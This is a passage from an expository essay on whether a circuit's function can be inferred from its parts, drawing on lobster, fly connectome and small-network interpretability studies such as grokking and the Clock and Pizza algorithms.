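Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested that expectation in simulation. They reduced the circuit to three model cells, one for each group, joined by seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in how easily various ions cross their membranes. That gives 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations of cells. Three of the synapses could each have any of six strengths and the other four any of five, which gives 6³ × 5⁴ = 135,000 combinations of strengths. They ran all 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits.

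A circuit passed the first test if its cells fired in the right order. The second test was much stricter and was based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed it only if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, all fell within the range found in the animals.

| Circuits | Number | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
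| Fired in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Matched the lobsters on all 15 features | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The circuits that passed the strict test varied widely. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength that Prinz and colleagues had tried, from zero (no synapse) to the strongest. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak. Physiologists had already found that this synapse is weak in real animals, which supports the models.

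Prinz and colleagues picked one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found 633 others that differed from it by less than 10% on every feature. Even among these close matches, the strengths of most synapses varied over the whole range.

For example, suppose the delay before a neuron fires equals the strength of the inhibition it receives multiplied by the neuron's sluggishness. A strength of 2 and a sluggishness of 6 give a delay of 12, but so do a strength of 3 and a sluggishness of 4. Someone who measures only the delay cannot tell which pair produced it. The real circuit has many more quantities that can compensate for one another in this way.

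Nearly 98% of the circuits failed, so not every combination of strengths works. The 2.2% figure depends on which strengths Prinz and colleagues chose to try, so it doesn't mean much by itself. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built. The doubt is reasonable, because lobsters might use only a small fraction of the combinations that would work. However, experimenters had found that the same neuron's membrane properties can differ severalfold from one animal to another. A later study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, used a simpler kind of model neuron and also found that circuits with similar rhythms varied widely. Seven of their 15 adjustable quantities covered more than 94% of the permitted range.

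Which combinations lobsters really use hardly matters for the question of trust, because if hundreds of thousands of mechanisms produce the right rhythm, producing it is weak evidence for any one of them.

### One circuit, several rhythms

The crab's circuit can also produce different rhythms without any change in which neurons are connected. Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave, often for much longer than an ordinary signal lasts. In the stomatogastric ganglion, the neuromodulator dopamine weakens a potassium current that delays a neuron's recovery from inhibition, so the neuron fires earlier in the cycle. Other neuromodulators change the speed of the rhythm or the strength of particular synapses.

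Randi and colleagues describe this as selecting from a menu of possible circuits. A wiring diagram shows which circuits are possible but not which one is currently active. Even someone who knew every synapse in the ganglion would need to know which chemicals were present to predict its rhythm.

Neuromodulators may also help distinguish mechanisms that look alike. In the arithmetic above, suppose a chemical adds 1 to the strength of the inhibition. The first neuron's delay becomes 3 × 6 = 18 and the second's becomes 4 × 4 = 16, so the two delays no longer match. Prinz and colleagues accept that fewer of their circuits might pass if each also had to behave correctly under a range of neuromodulators.

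### Two different shortages

A good wiring diagram was not enough for either the worm or the crab, but for different reasons. Researchers could not work out from the worm's wiring which signals would pass, let alone what most of the circuits were for. This counts against a version of the components-first view on which a complete map would be sufficient. It counts much less against the view that careful study of the parts can succeed, because the most direct remedy was to measure more about the parts.

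In the crab, researchers had the structure and a precise description of the rhythm, but a great many mechanisms still fitted both. This refutes the idea that the right mechanism will be easy to recognise once the function is clear. It is compatible with the function-first view, which does not require a description of function to be enough to identify the mechanism.

A defender of the function-first view could answer that 15 features of one rhythm, measured under one set of conditions, do not fully characterise what the circuit does. This is the best reply, and some evidence supports it. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that disturbing a circuit can reveal differences that do not appear in its normal output. For instance, injecting current into one neuron shifts the timing of the rhythm, and the size of the shift can indicate how strong the connections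 are.

But to do that experiment, someone has to know which neuron to put the electrode in. The fuller description would come partly from intervening on the components, so it could not be finished before the study of the mechanism began, which is closer to the joint view.

Underdetermination also depends on how much detail an explanation includes. Nobody could infer the exact strength of a lobster's synapses from its rhythm. The broader claim that LP and PY neurons fire because they rebound from inhibition is much safer, because physiologists have watched isolated neurons rebound. The simulations add little support for this claim, since Prinz and colleagues had chosen only LP and PY cells that rebound.

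## The fruit fly: wiring read with a hypothesis about function

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 460 times as many neurons in its brain as the worm has in its whole body. In 2024 FlyWire, a project to map the brain of one female fly, published a connectome of 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A map of that size ought to be harder to read than the worm's, but researchers had some idea what to look for when studying two of the fly's abilities, seeing motion and keeping track of direction. Theorists had proposed how a circuit for each might work decades before anyone traced the wiring.

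### Delay and multiply

In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt published a theory of how beetles see motion, without recording from any neurons. They held a beetle by its back inside a striped drum and gave it a light straw globe to grip. As the beetle walked, the globe turned under its feet and repeatedly brought it to forks. When the drum rotated, the beetle more often took the branch that led the same way as the stripes, and the proportion of these choices measured how strongly it responded to the motion.

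One light receptor can't tell which way a spot is moving, because the spot brightens it in the same way from either side. Hassenstein and Reichardt proposed that the beetle compares neighbouring receptors at slightly different times. Suppose receptor A is on the left and B on the right, and each gives 1 when a bright spot is on it and 0 otherwise. The detector delays A's signal by one moment and multiplies it by B's current signal. It also delays B's signal and multiplies that by A's current signal. The output is the difference between the two products. For a spot moving to the right:

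| Moment | A | B | Delayed A × B | Delayed B × A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 × 0 = 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

A spot moving left gives −1, and a flash on both receptors at once gives 0. A spot that takes two moments to get from A to B also gives 0, so each detector responds best to a certain speed.

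The multiplication also predicts that some changes will make the beetles turn the wrong way. If a brightening counts as +1 and a darkening as −1, then when A brightens and B darkens after it, the output is −1, which means leftward motion, although the change went from left to right. The beetles did turn the wrong way when Hassenstein and Reichardt showed them changes like this. This is good evidence for something close to multiplication, and it came entirely from behaviour.

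Behaviour did not show which cells did the multiplying, or whether every animal used the same method. In 1965 Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed a different mechanism that could also distinguish leftward from rightward motion. They suggested that in the rabbit's retina, a spot moving in the wrong direction for a cell triggers a delayed inhibition, which arrives in time to cancel the cell's response.

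### What the T4 and T5 cells changed

Researchers took about half a century to find the cells that do this job in the fly. Each of the several hundred facets of its eye has a column of neurons behind it. Recordings published in 2013 showed that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges. Each type has four subtypes, which prefer different directions of motion. The cells that feed into them have no preferred direction, so the comparison between neighbouring points seems to take place in T4 and T5.

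This confirmed the core of the 1956 theory, that the direction of motion comes from comparing neighbouring points at different times. But the theory used a single detector for both brightening and darkening, while the fly uses a different kind of cell for each. The wiring also showed that a T4 cell receives signals from at least three positions along its preferred direction, while the theory required only two.

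In 2018 Gruntman, Romani and Reiser reported voltage recordings that made the multiplication harder to recognise. T4 received fast excitation from the middle of its field of view and delayed inhibition from one side, much as Barlow and Levick had suggested for rabbits. In 2022 Groschner and colleagues found that T4 does do something close to multiplying. Its response is especially large when excitation arrives just as another input stops inhibiting it. Each of the old theories was partly right about the fly, and researchers needed both the wiring and the recordings to find out which part.

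### A compass in the shape of a ring

Rats have neurons that fire when the head points in a particular direction. These neurons go on doing so in the dark, so they can't depend only on landmarks. In the 1990s theorists proposed a circuit that could keep track of direction in this way, now known as a ring attractor. A small version might have eight neurons, one for every 45 degrees:

- Each neuron excites its neighbours and, through other cells, inhibits neurons farther round the ring. Neighbours keep one another active and silence the rest, which leaves a single "bump" of activity.
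- The bump can sit anywhere on the ring and sustains itself, so the circuit remembers a direction without further input.
- When the animal turns by 45 degrees, signals about the turn push the bump one place round.
- Landmarks pull the bump back into line when errors build up.

In the fly, these neurons lie in a circle, though the theory did not require it, because the ring was only a convenient way to draw their connections. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) put flies on a floating ball surrounded by a screen and imaged neurons in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped region in the middle of the brain. They saw one bump of activity, which moved round the doughnut as the fly turned. The bump followed landmarks on the screen, and in darkness it still tracked the fly's turns, though less accurately as time passed.

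A bump that follows the fly's turns might still be a copy of a signal from elsewhere. Kim and colleagues (2017) tested this by using light to excite neurons at a different place on the ring. The old bump disappeared, and the new one stayed after the light went off and then behaved like a natural bump. A ring attractor should behave this way, and the result would be surprising if the neurons only copied a direction worked out elsewhere.

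The case is among the best evidence for putting function first. Theorists asked what a circuit would need to hold a direction, and their answer for rats predicted the result of an experiment on an insect. The case also shows the limits of this approach. The theory did not specify which cells would inhibit others or push the bump, so anatomists had to find them. Theorists had also usually imagined a ring of many neurons. The fly's ring has only a few dozen, so they had to work out how such a small ring could hold the bump steady at every angle.

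### Training a network with the fly's wiring

Researchers had a theory of the motion circuit and recordings from it before they had a full wiring diagram. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) asked how much a researcher could have worked out from the wiring and the task without recordings of activity.

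Lappalainen and colleagues simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types. Electron micrographs supplied the connections and the number of synapses in each. For most connections, data on which genes the cells use showed whether the connection excites or inhibits. Nobody had measured how strong a single synapse is, how quickly each type of neuron responds or what its resting voltage is. They assumed that all cells of a type are alike, which left 734 numbers to find.

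They found these numbers by showing the simulated eye clips from *Sintel*, an animated film, while a training program adjusted the numbers until the network could estimate how each part of the picture was moving. A small extra network computed this estimate from the neurons' activity at a single instant. It couldn't detect motion by itself, so the simulated fly circuit had to do the comparison across time.

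Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models, which ended up with different parameter values, and compared the results with 26 earlier studies of real neurons. Together, the models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark. The best single model got 30 right. The models also identified T4 and T5 as the detectors of moving bright and dark edges, and correctly predicted that their main input cells have no preferred direction. In the best group of models, T4 worked by fast excitation and delayed inhibition from one side, as in the 2018 recordings. The prediction for one input cell to T5 was wrong.

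These are predictions in the sense that the models were not trained on the recordings. But the recorded responses had already been published, and Lappalainen and colleagues chose motion detection as the task because decades of physiology had shown that this circuit performs it. The models also suggest that five other cell types may respond to moving bright edges, and checking this would be a stricter test that has not yet been done.

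The most useful part of the study for the dispute over function and parts is a series of versions with something removed:

| What the model had | Light or dark preference | Which cells detect direction | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and the motion task | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring, but random settings instead of training | Good | Poor | Poor |
| The task, signs and cell-to-cell connections, but no synapse counts | Good | Good | Poor |
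| The task, but only which types of cell connect | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The wiring was enough to predict whether a cell prefers light or dark, and the task added little. Predicting a cell's preference for direction required both the wiring and the task. This fits the joint view well, but the comparison is a little unfair to the components-first view, because a researcher who held that view would measure the missing properties of the neurons rather than fill them in at random.

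Even the full wiring and the task together left some doubt. For the T4 subtype that prefers upward motion, the 50 models fell into three groups. The group that correctly preferred upward motion had an average task error of 5.297, compared with 5.316 for the group that preferred downward motion and 5.357 for the group with no preference. The upward and downward groups differed by less than half a per cent, which is weak evidence for choosing between them. A recording from that subtype would settle which direction it prefers, and would also identify the models that had two of its input cells right.

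Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the method worked partly because each neuron connects to few others, which limits how the network can do the task. To test this, they trained artificial networks to read handwritten digits, then trained new networks with the same connections and compared the activity of matching units. The typical correlation was 0.85 when units had 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 when they had 80%. Adding rough estimates of the strength of each connection raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases.

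### How many neurons to record

Many different mechanisms can produce the same rhythm in the crab's stomach. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how many recordings it takes to narrow down the possible mechanisms when the wiring is known. They used a simulated network, the "teacher", in place of a brain. A second network, the "student", had the teacher's connections but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons. They trained the student to match the recorded activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest.

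Given recordings from a few neurons, the student did far better than chance, but it failed without the teacher's wiring. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tried this on several networks, including one based on the fly's sense of direction. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, not on how many neurons it had. In a ring attractor, for example, the position of the bump largely determines what every neuron is doing, so recording a few neurons reveals a lot about the others.

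This is encouraging for researchers with a connectome and a microscope. But the teacher was also a simulation, and the student already had neurons of the right general kind, so only their settings had to be found. Real neurons may behave in ways that the student's equations can't match under any settings. The result is also about predicting activity, and someone could predict the activity of every neuron on the ring without realising that the bump represents the fly's direction.

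### Feeding and grooming from wires and transmitters

The strongest result for the components-first view came from a model with no training at all. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. Every neuron follows the same simple rules:

1. Without input, it rests at −52 millivolts and stays silent.
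2. When a neuron connected to it fires, its voltage rises or falls, depending on the other neuron's transmitter, in proportion to the number of synapses between them.
3. The voltage then leaks back towards rest.
4. If it reaches −45 millivolts first, the neuron fires and resets.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it drinks with. When Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons fire in a simulation of the fly's brain, the signal reached MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. This depended on the actual wiring, since MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations when they shuffled the connection strengths at random.

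They then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and, using light, in living flies:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that they would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that they would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right 95% of the time, but most neurons do not affect the proboscis, so always guessing "no" would have been right 87% of the time. More impressively, 10 of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were right, or 84% excluding this screen.

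Two of the successes are especially good evidence. Earlier work had suggested that the Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons opposed feeding, though not enough to stop the response to strong sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions. Researchers could therefore use the wiring to correct a description of what the neurons do, as the components-first view allows.

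The other success concerns grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same neuron in the grooming circuit, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Someone who looked only at those numbers would expect both groups to excite it. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would excite it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. The other group's effect may be weaker because that group also excites three cells that seem to inhibit the same neuron, but nobody has tested this in flies.

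Shiu and colleagues still had to make several assumptions:

- **The strength of a synapse.** They chose one value for the whole brain, so that sugar neurons firing 100 times a second drove MN9 to about 80% of its maximum. Raising or lowering the value by 30% reduced the accuracy only to 88% or 85%.
- **The effect of glutamate.** This transmitter can excite or inhibit in flies, and they assumed that it always inhibits. If it always excites instead, the model no longer predicts that Ir94e neurons oppose feeding.
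- **Silence at rest.** A silent neuron cannot become any quieter, so the model misses cases in which a cell works by releasing another from inhibition. This may be why it was wrong about a feeding neuron named Phantom.
- **No signals outside the synapses.** The model omits neuropeptides, which had caused trouble in the worm. It also failed on a neuron called Usnea, which seems to need them.

The researchers also knew a good deal about function before they began. They chose feeding and grooming because earlier work had identified the sensory neurons at one end and the outputs at the other. They used recordings of how the next cells along respond to sugar and water to check which sensory neurons were which. The model then filled in the path between these known ends. Its predictions depended on this knowledge of function as well as on the wiring. The knowledge fell far short of a full characterisation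 of what the fly's brain does, but it was enough for the predictions to deserve some trust.

Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, studied a less well-understood case. Seung predicted from the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system that they respond to edges at particular angles and help the fly to see shapes. If recordings confirm this, it will be a better example of inferring function from wiring, though researchers studying mammals had long worked with ideas about edges and angles.

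Other readings of the fly's wiring conflict. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* notes that short paths connect almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread easily across the whole brain. Its own analysis of the same kind of data suggests that neurons form small groups that hardly affect one another. Researchers will have to stimulate neurons and measure how others respond to find out which reading is right.

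### Has anyone simulated a whole fly?

In 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is now head of engineering, said it had "uploaded" a fly. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* describes the company's video, in which a virtual fly walks around a sandpit looking for banana and sometimes stops to groom. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

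The brain map was real, but it did not include the body. A fly also has a nerve cord, which works much like a spinal cord. According to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, researchers had mapped the brain and the cord separately and had matched up only a minority of the neurons that join them. Eon said in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that it could not trace the motor neurons, so it connected the virtual body to brain signals it knew accompanied certain movements. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company also used reinforcement learning to join the pieces.

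Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues responded with a deliberately absurd model. They connected a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network between the two until the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so the virtual fly's walking can't show that the model has the right brain. Reviewers of their paper, *The digital sphinx*, agreed with the warning but wanted better controls, such as a shuffled or random network in place of the worm's. One also pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's circuit might supply a rhythm that helps the fly walk.

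The virtual body can also mask flaws in the brain model. Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with brain emulation, notes that if the body can already balance, walk and groom, almost any input will produce what looks like behaviour. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly was not a full copy, and suggested calling it an "embodied model", which is a much better description. Without published details or a comparison with random wiring, the video gives very little reason to think that the fly's connectome produced the behaviour. Shiu's earlier paper, which did include a comparison with shuffled connections, deserves far more trust.

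The missing nerve cord has since become less of a problem. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and the rest of its central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. Within days, people had posted videos of simulated fly brains playing computer games. Mineault (2026) examined the programs behind them in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. In Beat Saber, the player slices blocks in time to music. The maker of the simulated fly that played it had trained it too closely on one piece of music, and the fly made little use of what it saw.

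A more careful hobby project, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), runs all 166,700 neurons of the male map with the settings from Shiu's model. It receives webcam images and drives a small walking machine, whose movements feed back into the simulated sense of balance. But its designer had to decide how an image becomes nerve signals. A separate program detects motion in the webcam images and sends the result to the simulated T4 and T5 cells, so the fly's wiring does not have to detect it.

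## Small artificial networks trained on known tasks

When researchers train a small artificial network to do one piece of arithmetic, they specify the task exactly in advance and can read every weight. Researchers who study the fly, by contrast, have to guess how strong its synapses are and can only partly describe what its brain does. If knowing the function were enough to determine the mechanism, researchers should have little trouble determining it in these artificial networks.

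### Adding on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that adds modulo 113, meaning that it adds two numbers, divides by 113 and keeps the remainder. The network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the networks behind language models. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

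At first the network memorised those sums and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right as well. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They concluded that the network adds by rotating around a circle:

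1. It places each number on a circle. The number a goes at the angle wa, which the network stores as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. It combines the two inputs to get the angle of their sum, since cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
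3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)). A cosine is never more than 1, and this one reaches 1 only when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The method is easy to follow by hand with a modulus of 7. Take 3 + 6, which is 9, or 2 modulo 7. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of 0.43, and the number 6 has a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of −0.78. Then:

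- cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78) = −0.22
- sin(w(a+b)) = (0.43 × 0.62) + (−0.90 × −0.78) = 0.97

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is where the number 2 sits. The scores for all seven answers, with a second frequency added, are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
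| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores 0.38 higher than the next-best answer with one frequency and 1.60 higher with two. The extra frequencies matter more with a larger modulus. With a modulus of 113, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 at frequency k = 14, but it scores −0.99 at k = 35. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

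### How well the account did

The predicted scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Each frequency has a sine and a cosine, so the account implies that only ten patterns in the neurons' activity should matter. When Nanda and colleagues kept those ten patterns and deleted everything else, the network's error halved. When they deleted only those ten, the network did worse than guessing. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method, but with three or four frequencies each, and not the same ones.

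The account also revealed that the rotation mechanism was forming between about 1,400 and 9,400 rounds of training, while performance on unseen sums hardly changed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of tracking a mechanism as it develops. It also reports that a later account, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network loses its ability to generalise.

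Knowing the task helped, because rotation is a familiar way to represent modular addition. But the task did not require the waves, since a network could in principle have stored all 12,769 answers in a table. Researchers found the waves by examining the network's parts.

The interventions are better evidence for the choice of frequencies than for step 2. A procedure that used the same circles but combined the two numbers differently would also fail if the circles were deleted.

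### The Clock and the Pizza

A few months later, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described a procedure of this kind in networks that add modulo 59. They called it the Pizza, and used the name Clock for the method that Nanda and colleagues had found.

A Pizza network also places the two numbers on a circle, but then finds the point halfway between them. With a modulus of 7, the pairs 1 + 1, 0 + 2, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 all give 2, and their four midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

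The method works less well when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is on the circle, but the midpoint of 3 and 6 is only 0.22 of the way from the centre to the edge. All the lines meet at the centre, so midpoints near it are easy to confuse. A Pizza network should therefore give the right answer a lower score when the inputs are nearly opposite, whereas in a Clock network the distance between them should make no difference.

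Zhong and colleagues compared two designs. The first was an ordinary transformer, whose attention mechanism sets how much the network draws on each input and can in effect multiply the inputs together. Its scores depended little on the distance between the inputs, as expected if it used the Clock method. The second design kept attention constant, and its scores depended strongly on the distance. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the second design's outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. They also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from one method to the other as the amount changed.

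So two networks can do the same task perfectly by different methods, and their outputs can differ only in confidence. Many of the networks did not clearly use either method. By a strict test, only about 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

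### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets people identify a number from its remainders. The only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 is 14.

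Because 59 and 113 are prime, a network cannot use exact remainders in this way. Instead, each frequency favours a set of candidate answers, and only the right answer is in every set. In the table for 3 + 6, the first frequency gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and the second to 2, 5 and 6. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained fitted this pattern.

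In December 2025, some of the same researchers examined the signals that reach the neurons in hundreds of trained networks and in two that Zhong and colleagues had published (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). In the published Clock network, these signals formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza network. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

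Their evidence about the signals is strong because it comes from so many networks, but they define "the same" loosely. In one of their designs the signals formed a doughnut shape instead of a disc, and they counted this as the same kind of solution because flattening the doughnut gives the disc. The difference in outputs that Zhong and colleagues measured still needs explaining. Whether there are two algorithms or one depends partly on how much detail an "algorithm" includes, and an exact description of the task does not settle how much it should include.

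### Shuffling five cards

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine shuffles of five cards. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Mathematicians call such a set of operations a group, because any two combine into another in the set and each can be undone.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and scores each candidate answer by comparing its matrix with the product. The rotations used in modular addition are a special case. In their main network, the most important matrices were four by four. With these matrices, a candidate's score is the number of cards it puts in the right place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an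 answer with two cards swapped scores 2.

These scores, together with a simpler one for whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, explained about 85% of the variation in the outputs. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the network's outputs with the predicted scores, its error fell by 70%. Removing the matrix product from the neurons' activity ruined the network's performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same design and reached a different conclusion. They looked at each neuron's input before the rule that replaces negative sums with zero. Almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, which depended on broad families of shuffles, such as all those that move card 1 to place 3. Mathematicians call these families cosets. A typical neuron works like this:

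1. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some place. It contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on the place.
2. The second shuffle moves the card in some place to place 5. It contributes the opposite of the number for that place.
3. If both numbers are for the same place, they cancel. Card 1 has then ended up in place 5, and the neuron is silent.
4. If they are for different places, the sum is positive or negative. The neuron fires if it is positive, and a partner with the signs reversed fires if it is negative.

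With a detector for each of the 25 combinations of card and place, the network could identify any shuffle without multiplying matrices.

The outputs were poor evidence for choosing between the two accounts. Suppose each silent pair of neurons adds one point to every answer that puts the pair's card in the pair's place. Each answer's total is then the number of cards it puts in the right place, which is the matrix score plus one. An excellent match between the predicted scores and the outputs therefore did little to show that the network multiplies matrices.

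The better evidence came from inside the neurons. Stander and colleagues' account required a few evenly spaced values there, which Chughtai and colleagues' account gave no particular reason to expect. Stander and colleagues also tested their circuit with interventions, but they still thought it "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions", even in such a simple setting.

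McCracken and colleagues say this work refutes the claim that networks learn matrix multiplication for every group. But Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) write in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* that a later paper by Wu and colleagues reconciled the two descriptions. That is plausible, because each number in the card-tracking scheme is a weighted sum of entries in the four-by-four matrices. Chughtai and colleagues seem to have been right about what information the network stores but less accurate about how the network uses it.

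They had also trained 50 networks from different random starts, and the networks used different matrices and different numbers of them. They had expected no matrices larger than four by four, but larger ones were common. So even a correct explanation of one network would not have fully explained the others.

### Working out the code from the task

Jeong and colleagues have since used the symmetries of the shuffle-combining task to calculate, before training, which sets of patterns would be adequate for a network's internal code. The code assigns a list of numbers to each of the 120 shuffles, and in principle it could use up to 120 independent patterns. The smallest adequate sets have 16 patterns, and there are only two such sets.

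They tested this by restricting the code:

- Networks restricted to one of the 16-pattern sets began to generalise after a median of 150 training steps, compared with 64,050 for unrestricted networks.
- Networks restricted to an inadequate set never generalised, and their accuracy stopped at a ceiling that Jeong and colleagues had calculated beforehand. For example, a network that can represent only whether a shuffle is even or odd can be right at most once in 60 tries.

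Unrestricted networks also moved towards the predicted patterns on their own, long before their accuracy on unseen cases rose.

This is some of the best evidence for starting with function. Jeong and colleagues derived a prediction about the inside of a network from the task alone, and it passed tests it could have failed. But the prediction does not identify the whole mechanism. The matrix entries and the card-tracking numbers both fit within the same 16 patterns, so it would not have settled the dispute between Chughtai and Stander. The tie between two sets also applies only to the smallest adequate codes, and many of Chughtai and colleagues' networks used larger ones.

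### Counting the explanations that pass

The disputes over addition and shuffling each involved two or three explanations that someone had thought of. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks so small that they could search for all the explanations that pass the usual tests. Their main example had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It had learned "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to compute this, such as "at least one, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

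Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies:

- **Circuit first.** A researcher finds a part of the network that can do the task alone, then works out what each neuron in it computes. In this network, 85 parts did the task perfectly. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.
- **Algorithm first.** A researcher writes down a recipe, then looks for neurons that match its steps. A match is perfect if changing the neurons always has the same effect on the output as changing the steps. Méloux and colleagues tried only two recipes and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each recipe.

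Larger networks had more explanations. The circuit-first strategy gave a median of 38 explanations for networks with two neurons in each layer and 910,000 for those with five. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match under the algorithm-first strategy.

These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues counted the same recipe in two places as two incompatible explanations, but both could be true if the network contains two copies of the same step. Also, the whole network may not rely on a part that can do the task alone. Neither point accounts for the perfect matches for two different recipes.

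Exclusive or is also an unusually undemanding task, with only four possible inputs. Many mechanisms can get all four right, just as many could produce the right rhythm in the crab's stomach. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. This supports the function-first view, because it suggests that requiring a system to do more can narrow down its possible mechanisms. But the problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

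Méloux and colleagues do not insist that an explanation be unique. They accept that someone who wants only to predict or control a network could use any explanation that works. For people who want to understand the network, they suggest stricter standards. An explanation might have to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out, or pass several different kinds of test. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since it seems odd to reject a completely different account because it needs one more neuron. They also acknowledge that uniqueness may be impossible.

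The practical view is reasonable as long as the explanations agree about the cases that matter, which may include unusual inputs and changes to the network.

### Testing whether two networks work the same way

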